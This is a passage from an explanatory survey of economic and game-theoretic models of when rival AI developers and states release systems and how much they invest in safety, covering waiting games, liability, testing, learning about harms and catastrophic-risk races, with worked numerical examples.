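Weeds finds that two firms competing for a patent may both wait, even though either could start first and win it. In some cases, one firm invests early and the other follows later. In others, both invest at the same time, later than a firm with no rival would. Once one firm starts, it could win the patent at any moment, so the other has less reason to keep waiting and soon invests too. Starting first would therefore gain a firm little time alone, so each prefers to wait. Weeds compares the firms to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until someone breaks away near the end. When both firms wait like this, the first investment comes even later than it would if they planned their research together, because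 cooperating firms would stagger their projects.

Competition can therefore delay investment even when being first is an advantage. Billette de Villemeur and colleagues also find that uncertain demand makes a war of attrition more likely. Weeds's model fits the decision to start an expensive training run better than the decision to release a finished model, because a developer cannot recover the money it spends on training but can withdraw a model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Waiting for uncertainty to clear is less valuable when a launch is easier to reverse.

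### Delaying to keep an incumbent from responding

An entrant may have a different reason to wait. *Disruptive Timing* models an incumbent that sells a product based on an existing technology and an entrant that chooses when to enter with a new technology. After entry, the incumbent can keep its existing product or switch to the new technology at a fixed cost, immediately or later. Each firm gets better at whichever technology it uses.

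If the new technology improves slowly compared with the existing one, an early entry may provoke the incumbent to switch at once. If the entrant waits, the incumbent becomes more committed to its existing product, until switching is no longer profitable. In one illustration, the entrant enters at the start if the incumbent's switching cost is 0.2 or 1.5. The incumbent switches immediately in the first case and never in the second. At an intermediate cost of 1, the entrant waits until time 1.21, and the incumbent never switches.

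The paper suggests the internet company Cloudflare as a possible example. Cloudflare entered the market for delivering web content more than ten years after its software-based approach had become well known. By then, the established firm, Akamai, had invested heavily in specialised hardware, and it had still not switched in 2025. But the paper acknowledges that this history doesn't show whether Cloudflare delayed on purpose.

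If the new technology improves quickly, an entrant does better to launch early instead. It can then gain experience while the incumbent still profits well from its old product and is reluctant to switch. By the time a late entrant arrives, the incumbent is ready to switch. *Disruptive Timing* applies this reasoning to ChatGPT and Google. Google invented the transformer, the design ChatGPT relies on, in 2017, but OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022 and gained more than 100 million users in two months. The paper argues that Google's slow response may have been rational, because replacing its search engine at once would have cost it tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars in profit.

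AI has continued to improve quickly, so an AI entrant that wants to keep an established business from responding probably gains more by entering early. The model applies less well to two frontier developers that already sell similar systems, because neither has to abandon an older technology to respond to the other.

### When rivalry raises spending on safety

Waiting games show that competition doesn't always bring launches forward, and it doesn't always reduce safety work either. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to run customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives customers bad legal advice, the agency bears the cost. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for additional safety training, and each agency negotiates with the provider over the price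 of access.

Tsoy finds that the competing businesses generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and helps it win sales from its rivals. The agency counts those sales as a gain, but for the industry they are partly a transfer between firms.

This effect grows with the number of firms, although each firm aims for less safety training. Suppose that the firms' products are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), that doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents, and that the provider does little safety work itself. Tsoy's formulas then imply that two competing firms each aim for a level of safety training 15 percent above the one that maximises industry profit. With five firms, the figure is 53 percent. But the level each firm aims for is about 17 percent lower with five firms than with two,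 because each firm sells less and so gains less from preventing accidents.

The provider, however, may invest too little in safety. Its safety work benefits every business that uses the model, but it receives only part of that benefit through the fees it negotiates. The businesses would collectively be willing to pay for more, but they don't because each negotiates separately.

Tsoy's model covers everyday failures such as toxic answers and bad advice, but not catastrophic risks or the choice of release dates. Competition raises safety spending in the model because the firm that deploys an unsafe system pays for the resulting accidents. If the harm fell mainly on other people, the firm would have less reason to prevent it. When Anthropic or OpenAI sells a model to other businesses, it is the provider in Tsoy's model, so the finding about safety spending applies to its customers and not to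 the developer.

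## Adding a safety risk that only tests or a launch can reveal

In Qi's model, a developer makes a system less harmful just by spending longer on it. Choi and colleagues assume that a system is either safe or unsafe from the start, and that its developer doesn't know which. In their model, extra time makes a launch safer only if the developer uses it to find out.

A launch reveals whether a system is safe, because an unsafe one causes a catastrophe in its first period on the market. The firm can then withdraw it before it does more harm. A firm that waits can spend the period testing the system internally. The tests never flag a safe system as unsafe, but they may miss an unsafe one, so a clean result makes danger less likely without ruling it out.

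### One firm deciding alone

Take a firm with no rival. It earns 1 per period from a safe system and pays a liability of 5 if the system is unsafe. It puts the chance of an unsafe system at 20 percent and gives profit in both periods equal weight. If it launched an untested system for one period only, it would expect to lose money:

0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2

Choi and colleagues call this the static payoff. The launch can still be worthwhile, because a safe system goes on earning in the second period while an unsafe one comes off the market:

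launch now = 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 5 = 0.6

If the firm tests first, it gives up the first period's profit, but it pays the liability only when the test misses a danger:

test first = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × (1 − detection rate) × 5

The detection rate is the share of unsafe systems that the test catches. Testing first is worth 0.7 at a detection rate of 90 percent and 0.5 at 70 percent. The firm therefore waits if the rate is above 80 percent.

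The same reasoning gives cut-offs for other levels of risk, still with a liability of 5:

| Detection rate | Launch untested | Test first, launch if the result is clean | Never launch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | risk below 29% | at no level of risk | risk above 29% |
| 60% | risk below 25% | 25% to 33% | risk above 33% |
| 90% | risk below 18% | 18% to 67% | risk above 67% |

A test that catches fewer than half of unsafe systems never changes the firm's decision, because whenever launching after such a test would be profitable, launching without testing is more profitable. A better test makes the firm more careful with fairly safe systems, but it also leads the firm to launch some systems it would otherwise have shelved. For example, if a system has a 50 percent chance of being unsafe, the firm never launches it when the only test available catches 60 percent of unsafe systems. If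 the test catches 90 percent, a clean result lowers that chance to 9 percent, and the firm launches.

A social planner would use cut-offs of the same form, but would count consumers' benefits as well as profit, and the full harm instead of the firm's liability. The two sets of cut-offs match at only one level of liability, and Choi and colleagues use this result to design a liability rule.

### Two firms with perfect tests

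In the full model, two identical firms have systems that tend to share flaws. A correlation of 0 means that whether one system is safe is independent of whether the other is, and a correlation of 1 means that both are safe or both are unsafe. With a correlation of 0.5 and the same 20 percent risk, both systems are safe with probability 0.72, both are unsafe with probability 0.12, and exactly one is safe with probability 0.16.

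Firms that launch in the same period split the market equally. They also split the liability, so a firm with half the market loses 2.5 instead of 5 if its system is unsafe. If only one firm launches early and its system turns out to be safe, it keeps the first-mover share m when the other firm launches.

With perfect tests, an early launch teaches the firms nothing that they couldn't learn by waiting. If both wait, each shares the market when both systems are safe and has the market to itself when only its own is safe:

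0.72 × 0.5 + 0.08 × 1 = 0.44

If both launch early, they split the static loss of 0.2 and then each earn the same 0.44 in the second period, so each expects 0.34. Waiting is therefore better for them jointly.

A firm that launches alone bears the whole loss of 0.2 but gains a larger market share later. The extra share matters only if both systems are safe, so a firm gains 0.72 × (m − 0.5) by launching first and loses the same amount by launching second.

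| First-mover share m | Payoff from launching alone (0.44 if both wait) | Payoff from waiting while the rival launches (0.34 if both launch) | Equilibrium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.312 | 0.368 | Both wait |
| 0.7 | 0.384 | 0.296 | Both wait, or both launch |
| 0.8 | 0.456 | 0.224 | Both launch |

Whatever its rival does, a firm does better to wait at m = 0.6 and to launch at m = 0.8. At m = 0.8, competition lowers each firm's payoff by 0.10. The firms' behaviour changes at m = 0.64 and m = 0.78.

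Between those values, each firm wants to do what its rival does. Choi and colleagues call the bad equilibrium in this range, where both firms launch early, a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out. Neither firm would launch early if it were sure that the other would wait. At m = 0.7, a firm should launch if it thinks the chance that its rival will launch is above 56 percent. At m = 0.75, the threshold is 20 percent. A small loss of trust can therefore start a rush even if the technology and the market haven't changed.

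The fear of missing out depends on the assumption that liability shrinks with market share. A firm that launches alongside a rival bears only half the static loss, so it loses less by joining a rush than by starting one. The assumption is reasonable for harms that grow with use, such as bad advice to customers, but less so for a catastrophe that a single malicious user could cause. If each firm had to pay the full 5 whenever its own system was unsafe, two firms that launched together would expect to lose 0.16 each. No first-mover share would then make it worthwhile to follow a rival into an early launch. At m = 0.8, one firm would launch early and the other would wait.

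Similarity between the systems makes rushing more attractive when tests are perfect. If a firm's own system is safe, a higher correlation makes it more likely that the rival's is safe too and that the two will have to share the market. Both firms are certain to rush only if m is above 0.81 when their systems are unrelated, but this threshold falls to 0.75 when the systems are identical.

In this example, a rush also leaves society worse off than if both firms waited, provided the total harm from an unsafe system is more than four times what firms and consumers together gain from a safe one in a period.

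### When each firm waits for the other to experiment

If tests can miss dangers, a rival's launch becomes a source of information. Suppose that the two systems are identical in safety (a correlation of 1), that the test catches 85 percent of unsafe systems and that m is only 0.55. The risk and the liability stay the same. Choi and colleagues' formulas give these payoffs, with A's first:

| | B launches early | B waits |
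| --- | --- | --- |
| A launches early | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.24, 0.36 |
| A waits | 0.36, 0.24 | 0.26, 0.26 |

Each firm does better by waiting, whatever the other does. If its rival launches, the waiting firm gets a perfect safety test and loses little market share. So neither launches early, although both would earn more if they launched together. The firms are free-riding, as each leaves the other to provide a test that benefits both.

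This result depends heavily on firms keeping their test results private, even though the model lets them coordinate launch dates to maximise joint profit. If both systems are unsafe and each firm relies only on its own 85 percent test, there is a 28 percent chance that at least one firm will miss the danger and launch. If they pooled their results and launched only after two clean tests, that chance would fall to about 2 percent. Each firm would then expect 0.39 from waiting, compared with 0.30 from launching together. Even if the two tests always missed the same dangers, waiting would be worth 0.325, so in this example the firms would gain more by sharing test results than by using a public launch to reveal the risk.

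Free-riding that hurts the firms can still benefit society. Choi and colleagues find that if the two periods count equally and the total harm is large enough, society does best when neither firm launches early. Firms that both wait out of self-interest would then be doing what is best for society.

If the test is weaker and catches only 75 percent of unsafe systems, each firm expects to earn 0.18 if both wait and 0.24 if it launches alone. In equilibrium, one firm therefore launches and the other waits to see the result. Together they expect to earn 0.60, the same as if both had launched, because the systems are identical and a second launch would reveal nothing new.

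The watcher earns 0.36, however, so each firm would prefer the other to go first, as in the waiting games above. Choi and colleagues consider only equilibria in which the firms don't randomise. If nothing settles who goes first, there is also an equilibrium in which each firm launches with a probability of about 49 percent, leaving a 26 percent chance that neither launches.

### How risk, similarity and better tests change the outcome

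Choi and colleagues map the general case with the liability set equal to one period's profit. With a liability this low, an untested launch has a negative static payoff only if the risk is above 50 percent. If the risk is below 50 percent, both firms launch at once, which also maximises their joint profit.

With a first-mover share m of 0.7, firms may launch too early when the risk is between 50 and 58 percent. Between 58 and 73 percent, one or both firms hold back, even though joint profit would be highest if both launched early. Above 73 percent, neither firm launches early, and neither would gain from an agreement to do so. A larger first-mover share extends the range in which firms may launch too early, up to 64 percent when m is 0.9.

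These percentages depend on the low liability, so they don't indicate how dangerous a real system would have to be. The regimes also show only what can happen for some combination of test quality and similarity. Choi and colleagues define the regimes by assuming that firms settle on the better equilibrium when there are two. Without that assumption, fear of missing out can also cause a rush in the middle regime.

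Greater similarity between the firms' systems makes early launches more likely where firms are already inclined to rush, for the reason given above, but it generally makes waiting more likely where they are inclined to free-ride. In the example with an 85 percent test and m at 0.55, a firm would join its rival's early launch at a correlation of 0.5, because joining earns it 0.34 and watching earns 0.30. If the systems are identical, the firm would watch instead, because joining earns 0.30 and watching earns 0.36.

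The effect depends on whether a firm would change its plans after seeing its rival fail. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 and a firm's own 80 percent test has found no problem, so the firm puts the risk at 5 percent. That estimate falls to 2 percent if its rival's launch goes well and rises to 23 percent if the rival's system causes a catastrophe. A launch stops being profitable at 17 percent, so the firm stays out after a catastrophe. With a 90 percent test, the estimate after a rival's failure would be only 13 percent, and the firm would launch anyway. A firm that trusts its own test this much has nothing to gain from watching its rival, and a rival's early launch only makes it more eager to launch too.

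Better testing has no simple effect on whether competition distorts release dates. The table uses the original example, with a correlation of 0.5, and shows what the two firms do as the test improves. If both launch early, each earns 0.34 in every row.

| Detection rate | Each firm's payoff if both wait | m = 0.6 | m = 0.7 | m = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 0.28 | Both launch | Both launch | Both launch |
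| 90% | 0.36 | Either | Both launch | Both launch |
| 95% | 0.40 | Either | Either | Both launch |
| 100% | 0.44 | Both wait | Either | Both launch |

With the 80 percent test, launching early is the best the firms can do, even jointly. With the 90 percent test, they would do better to wait, but at m = 0.7 they still launch early. By Choi and colleagues' definition, the better test creates a race to the bottom. An even better test can end the race, as the perfect test does at m = 0.6. At m = 0.8, the first-mover advantage is so strong that the firms rush even with a perfect test, and each improvement in the test widens the gap between what they do and what would be best for them.

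In each column of the table, better tests either leave the firms' behaviour unchanged or move it towards waiting, so the table gives no reason to conclude that better tests can make firms more reckless. At m = 0.7, the firms launch early and earn the same with either the 80 percent or the 90 percent test. The 90 percent test gives them a better option, but competition prevents them from taking it.

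### When a delay helps people learn

All these results assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system after one period. If it could not, the single firm in the first example would expect to lose 0.2 in each of the two periods by launching untested. The launch would be worth −0.4 instead of 0.6.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes this the centre of a simple model of how quickly society should adopt AI. A planner chooses how widely to use AI in each of two periods. Only real use can reveal harm, and the wider the use, the more likely it is that any harm will come to light. If the planner can reverse adoption, it should adopt fully at once as long as the chance of harm is no higher than

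(1 + δ) × b / (d + δ × b)

where b is the benefit per period, d is the damage if AI is harmful and δ is the weight on the second period. (The paper's formula has a minus sign in the denominator, but its own derivation leads to a plus.) With a benefit of 1, damage of 6 and equal weights, the limit is 29 percent, the same as for the single firm with a weak test. A planner who could learn nothing from adoption would stop at 17 percent. The chance to learn therefore justifies a launch that would otherwise be too risky.

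If adoption is permanent, the same chance to learn should make an optimistic planner start with less adoption and a mildly pessimistic one start with more. At a risk of 15 percent, a planner who could learn nothing would adopt fully, while one who can learn should start at about 57 percent of full adoption and expand if no harm appears. At 18 percent, a planner who could learn nothing would not adopt at all, while one who can learn should start at about 46 percent. Gans puts the upper limit for such experiments at 23 percent with these numbers, but the model's payoffs imply a limit of about 19 percent, above which the planner does better not to adopt at all.

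Gans contrasts this with "lab learning", in which harm comes to light at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology:

| How people learn about harm | Effect on early adoption if society can reverse it | Effect if society cannot reverse it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From real use | Faster | Slower for optimists, faster for mild pessimists |
| In the lab, as time passes | None | Slower for optimists, none for pessimists |

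*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) makes the best-known economic case for delay, and it assumes lab learning. In the model, each sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one but may turn out to be harmful. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that have switched cannot go back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that there will never be one, and more sectors should switch.

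In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the chance that the technology is harmful starts at 20 percent, a disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive, and half of the sectors using the technology could not give it up. If the new technology grows at 2.6 percent a year and the old one at 2 percent, the economy should take about 40 years to switch completely. Their formula implies that no sector should switch for the first 18 years. During that time the estimated chance of harm falls from 20 to 9 percent, even though nobody is using the technology. If only use could reveal the harm, the estimate would stay at 20 percent for those 18 years.

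More surprisingly, faster progress calls for slower adoption if a disaster would do more damage than the technology is worth. With growth of 3.8 percent, the complete switch should take almost 60 years. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. And when its benefits grow quickly, most of their value lies far in the future, so a short delay loses relatively little of it. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that what people may learn from early adoption could justify trying the technology in a few sectors. Their timetable applies to a whole economy changing its methods of production, so it is little help in deciding whether a developer should hold back one model for a month.

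The better assumption for AI depends on the harm. Gans argues that lab tests work well when lab conditions resemble real use, as with many medicines and building materials. They work less well when the harm depends on how people respond over time. A test can show whether a model will explain how to make a weapon, but it cannot easily show how students will study once they all have the model.

The two kinds of learning can also depend on each other. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that learns both by expanding the use of a technology and by letting time pass, but can never scale back. A side effect may show up only when many people have used the technology for long enough, so neither a quick, wide launch nor a long, small trial would reveal it. Expanding slowly lets the firm stop at a lower level if bad news arrives. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore argue for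 a limit on how fast firms may scale up, which regulators would adjust as evidence comes in.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but a developer cannot take back an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. In these game-theoretic models, the developer of an open-weight system therefore has more reason to test before launching. Even a company that can switch its model off may be unable to undo the effects. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that once schools rely on language models, removing them may be impossible, even if they turn out to harm learning.

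How quickly harm appears also limits what a follower can learn from the leader's launch. Choi and colleagues assume that the follower sees the full result of that launch before deciding. In practice, a follower that waits a few weeks may learn whether outsiders can bypass the model's safeguards, but it won't learn about harms that take a year to develop.

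## Adding a disaster that would hit every developer

In Choi and colleagues' model, a developer that launches an unsafe system bears the loss from the catastrophe, while a rival that waited loses nothing and learns from the failure. Some AI researchers and company heads fear a worse disaster, such as people losing control of a very capable system, that would also ruin the developer that waited. This shared risk would not necessarily make every developer more careful, because holding back protects a developer only if its rivals also hold back.

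### Cutting safety to win

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, modelled several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, it causes a disaster and every team gets 0. If it works, the winner gets 1 and the others get 1 minus their "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

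Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety slightly raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth safety × enmity, because the prize exists only if the AI works. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

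safety × enmity / μ = 1/n

safety = μ / (enmity × n)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Adding teams lowers safety because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to be the one whose shortcut causes the disaster. The chance that a shortcut decides the race stays the same.

If every team knows everyone's capability, only the gap between the top two matters. The second team can win by setting its safety level below the leader's by slightly more than the gap. But it prefers to let the leader win if the leader's safety level is no higher than the gap divided by enmity, so the leader chooses that level. In a third version, each team knows only its own capability, and the weaker teams take the most risk.

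The table shows the chance of disaster when μ is 2, which means the range of possible capability is twice what a team could gain by giving up all its safety.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

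Information raises the risk because teams can use it to judge when a gamble is worthwhile. A weak team learns that it needs to gamble, and a team in second place learns how small a shortcut would be enough to put it ahead.

There are exceptions. If μ and enmity are both 0.5, two teams face a 78 percent risk when each knows only its own capability and a 67 percent risk when each also knows the other's. If μ is 4, enmity is still 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent, because the best of five teams is rarely weak enough to need a shortcut. The information in this model is only about capability, so the model gives developers no reason to hide safety test results. In the earlier example, launches were safer when firms shared those results.

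### Why careful development spreads in long races

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, let developers choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. The race ends when one of them achieves "AI supremacy" in some field and wins a large final prize. Until then, the developers share a market in proportion to their speed. Unsafe developers work faster and avoid the cost of precautions, but a disaster may wipe out everything they have earned. Developers in this model copy others who earn more instead of calculating an equilibrium, and Han and colleagues work out which behaviour takes over.

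In a short race, the final prize matters far more than sales along the way. Suppose that unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast. Two safe developers each expect half the prize. Two unsafe ones reach it sooner but may lose it, so both would do better to be safe if the risk of disaster is above

1 − 1/speed = 33%

However, an unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe one. Safe development therefore tends to spread only if the risk is above

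1 − 1/(3 × speed) = 78%

Between 33 and 78 percent, developers copy each other and end up developing unsafely, although they would all earn more if they were all safe. With five teams, the upper threshold rises to 94 percent, because one unsafe team is enough to win the race.

In a long race, the prize is too distant to outweigh years of ordinary sales. Han and colleagues give an example with a prize of 10,000, a market worth 4 per round and a safety cost of 1 per round. Some developers are conditionally safe: they start out safe, then copy their rival's previous move. If the risk of disaster is 60 percent and unsafe developers have a 10 percent chance per round of being caught and losing that round's sales, the formulas imply that conditionally safe developers have the advantage over unsafe ones when the race takes more than about 2,900 rounds. The model compares short races with long ones,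 and developers in it don't change strategy as the finish approaches. Still, it suggests that developers are most likely to skip precautions when they believe the decisive breakthrough is close.

In the main version of the model, a disaster hurts only the unsafe developer. When Han and colleagues let it hurt the rival too, the thresholds for a short race don't change, because a safe developer that faces an unsafe one has already lost the prize and has little more to lose. In a long race, sharing the harm makes unsafe development more common. If nobody monitors the developers in the example, conditionally safe ones have the advantage at any risk above 25 percent when only the unsafe developer suffers. When both suffer equally, they have it only above 50 percent, because being careful no longer protects a developer from its rival's disaster.

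Han and colleagues also conclude that governments should encourage risk-taking in some long races, where developers are more careful than would maximise their average earnings. But that average excludes effects on anyone else. If a disaster also harmed the public, more caution than the developers would choose could be good.

### Turning safety choices into release dates

Both of these models are about how careful developers are, not when they release, but in Han and colleagues' model, care directly determines the release date. If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, skipping precautions shortens development from 18 months to 12.

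Armstrong and colleagues' model doesn't include dates, but a team's score can stand for its head start. Suppose a full set of precautions takes twelve months, and two teams both know that the more capable one is three months ahead. If enmity is 1, the leader spends exactly its three-month lead on safety. It releases on the day its rival could have released with no precautions, and the chance of disaster is 75 percent.

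If enmity is 0.5, the leader can spend six months on safety and cut the risk of failure from 100 to 50 percent. Its rival could release first only by accepting a risk above 75 percent, and it would rather let the safer team win. The leader gains this extra time because its rival also fears the disaster, whereas in Qi's model a faster developer could delay because its rival's early product would be poor.

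### Tan's "suicide region"

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that fear of a shared disaster may not delay the first launch at all. In this preemption game, two states race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI). The longer they wait, the more safety research they complete. The chance that a system deployed at time t is safe is

π = 1 − e^(−λt)

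where λ is the rate at which safety research makes progress. Let V be the value of a safe AGI, I the cost of deploying it and D the cost of a disaster to each state. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

leader = π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

follower = −(1 − π) × D

The expected loss from a disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following. Leading is better than following whenever π × V exceeds I, however large D is. But leading is better than nobody deploying, which is worth 0, only if π × V exceeds I plus the expected loss from a disaster. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region". There, each state expects to lose by deploying but expects to lose more if its rival deploys first.

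For example, suppose I is 10, D is 100 and π is 80 percent. The suicide region then runs from V = 12.5 to V = 37.5. At V = 30, leading is worth −6 and following −20. If D is 1,000 instead, the region runs from 12.5 to 262.5. The larger disaster makes deployment unwise over a much wider range, but the race still begins at V = 12.5.

This removes the option value that made firms wait in Weeds's model, where a firm that held back could still use its money later. In Tan's model, a state that waits suffers the disaster anyway if its rival's system is unsafe, and wins nothing if it is safe. Tan reaches this conclusion by comparing payoffs, without calculating the option's value. Neither the growth nor the volatility of AGI's value affects the two limits of the region.

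Tan also contrasts the AGI race with a nuclear standoff. A state that refrains from a first strike normally survives, so a more destructive war gives it a stronger reason to refrain. A developer that holds back in the AGI race has no such protection if the other side deploys.

### Does the size of the disaster really not matter?

Tan compares payoffs at a single date and leaves the best time to deploy to later work. If V stays at 100, I is 10 and λ is 0.1 per month, Tan's conditions give the following dates:

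| Cost of a disaster to each state | Leading beats following after | Leading beats nobody deploying after | The two states together gain after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1.1 months | 8.0 months | 12.0 months |
| 1,000 | 1.1 months | 25.0 months | 31.5 months |

After 1.1 months, the chance of disaster is still 90 percent. States race this early only if each expects the other to deploy at almost the same moment, because the harm from a disaster cancels exactly only in that case. If one state holds back and this delays deployment, both benefit from the extra safety research.

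Suppose the rival needs another month to get ready. Deploying now is better than letting the rival deploy a month later, but only after 2.0 months if the loss from a disaster is 100, or 7.7 months if it is 1,000. The size of the disaster matters again, although both dates are still far too early. Tan's result therefore applies best to rivals that are very close.

A worse disaster also makes teams more careful in Armstrong and colleagues' model, because their own shortcuts make a disaster more likely. Enmity in the model is the difference between the payoffs from winning and losing, divided by the difference between the payoffs from winning and a disaster. If winning is worth 100 and losing 0, enmity is 0.5 when a disaster is worth −100 and 0.1 when it is worth −900.

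However, a state that believes it is more careful than its rival has a further reason to deploy first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". If a disaster would again mean a loss of 100, a state that puts its own chance of deploying safely at 80 percent and its rival's at 70 percent would deploy an AGI worth almost nothing to keep its rival from going first. The worse the possible disaster, the stronger this motive becomes. If both states believe they are the safer one, at least one is wrong. Tan sees the same reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

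Tan predicts that a smaller accident, or "warning shot", would not slow the race, because it would raise estimates of D, which cancels out. But an accident would probably also lower estimates of π, which does not. If states lowered their estimate of the chance of safe deployment from 80 percent to 40 percent, the value at which they start racing would double from 12.5 to 25.

Tan's assumption that the loser gets nothing is also harder to defend for companies than for states. Tan imagines that a state which comes second could lose its sovereignty, while an AI company that comes second can usually still find customers. If the follower kept 30 percent of the value, as in Qi's baseline, the suicide region in the first example would run from 31 to 54. At 40 percent it would disappear. (Tan prints a different condition for the region to exist, but it doesn't follow from the paper's own thresholds.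 If the winner takes everything, the region exists whenever a disaster would be costly and safety is incomplete.)

A penalty that only the first to deploy pays would not cancel out. Tan calculates that a penalty of twice D, the cost of global ruin, would delay deployment until it brought the two states a combined net gain, but acknowledges that nobody could post that much as collateral.

### When too many firms join the race

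*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds a similar trap in a race between companies that could end in "doom" for all of them. In this model, the Chicago one mentioned earlier, firms shift resources from safety to speed as more competitors enter.

There is also a critical number of firms above which achieving AGI changes from an expected gain to an expected loss for a firm, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explains, according to UChicago Harris (2026), that a disaster would hit a firm whether or not it was in the race, so the firm may as well try to win. The reasoning is the same as in Tan's suicide region, except that here the number of competitors leads firms to race at an expected loss.

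Suppose, for example, that AGI has a 60 percent chance of causing a disaster, that a disaster gives every firm a payoff of −100, and that a safe AGI gives the winner 100 and the other firms nothing. The expected payoff is then −20 for the winner and −60 for each loser. A firm would therefore stop everyone if it could, but if it can stop only itself, it would rather win than lose.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Below the critical number of firms, it can also make AGI safer when it arrives, because developers spend some of the extra resources on precautions, but above that number it makes AGI more dangerous. A likely reason is that a firm that expects to gain from AGI wants to protect that gain, while a firm that races only to stop others from winning cares mainly about speed.

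The effect of limiting access to computing power therefore depends on how many developers there are. A limit could make a crowded race safer, but it could leave a small group of developers with less to spend on safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result helps explain why some company heads warn about AI and ask for regulation while they keep investing billions of dollars in it. A rule that slows every firm removes some of the pressure to sacrifice safety, which a single firm can't easily do on its own.

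### Prisoner's dilemma or coordination game?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for RAND, shows that adding a disaster that would hit every developer can turn this into a different game.

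Two countries each choose whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or to accelerate by giving less attention to risk. Exactly one will get AGI first. A country that accelerates alone is more likely to be first, but if either accelerates, both suffer a shared loss. Suppose being first is worth 100, being second is worth 40, and a country that accelerates alone comes first 80 percent of the time. The table shows one country's expected payoff.

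| Shared cost | Neither accelerates | It accelerates alone | Only its rival accelerates | Both accelerate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 70 | 78 | 42 | 60 |
| 30 | 70 | 58 | 22 | 40 |

At a shared loss of 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 30, a country does better by accelerating only if its rival accelerates. This makes it a coordination game, in which both countries holding back and both accelerating are equilibria. The game changes from one type to the other at a shared loss of 18, which equals the expected benefit of accelerating alone.

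The table also shows when Tan's cancellation applies. If the rival accelerates, a country takes the shared loss of 30 whatever it does, so the loss cannot affect its choice. If the rival holds back, the country takes the loss only if it accelerates, and a large enough loss deters it from accelerating. Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe countries before a race begins, while a country already in a race has to assume that its rival will keep going.

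A country's best choice therefore depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to accelerate. At a shared cost of 30, it should hold back if it puts that chance below 40 percent. At a shared cost of 100, the threshold is 82 percent, so a larger disaster makes restraint possible even between countries that trust each other little. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that racing makes an opponent more likely to race too, so a country that races because it expects its rival to race can help make that expectation true. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* examines when rival firms would stop or slow down together, in a model where a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

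Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts many rounds and ends at random when AGI arrives. Until then, countries earn smaller returns from ordinary AI progress. Take the example with a shared cost of 10, and assume each country keeps to one pace throughout. If AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving in each round, a country holds back only if accelerating alone would cut its returns by more than 8 per round. If the chance is 10 percent, a cut of 0.9 is enough. As in Han and colleagues' model, restraint is easier when the final prize is further away, provided that careful development earns reasonable returns in the meantime.

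*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar conclusion about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, but assumes that nobody builds it if both sides pause. A side that would be building alone then compares the chance of winning with the chance of doom. The game becomes one of coordination when the risk of doom is above

value of winning / (value of winning + cost of doom)

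If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 percent. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have both put the risk at 10 percent or more. The harm of losing the race doesn't affect the threshold, because neither side loses to the other if both pause. Abraham and colleagues' version fits release timing better, because a developer that delays a launch usually still intends to release, and so does its rival.

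The threshold also depends on whose gains and losses count. One reader of the post points out that superintelligence could let the person making the decision live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. If that person considered winning as good as doom is bad, the threshold would be 50 percent. At a 15 percent risk, the same race could be a prisoner's dilemma for the head of a company with that view and a coordination game for a government that considers doom nine times as bad as winning is good.

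## Working out when rivals would stop or slow down together

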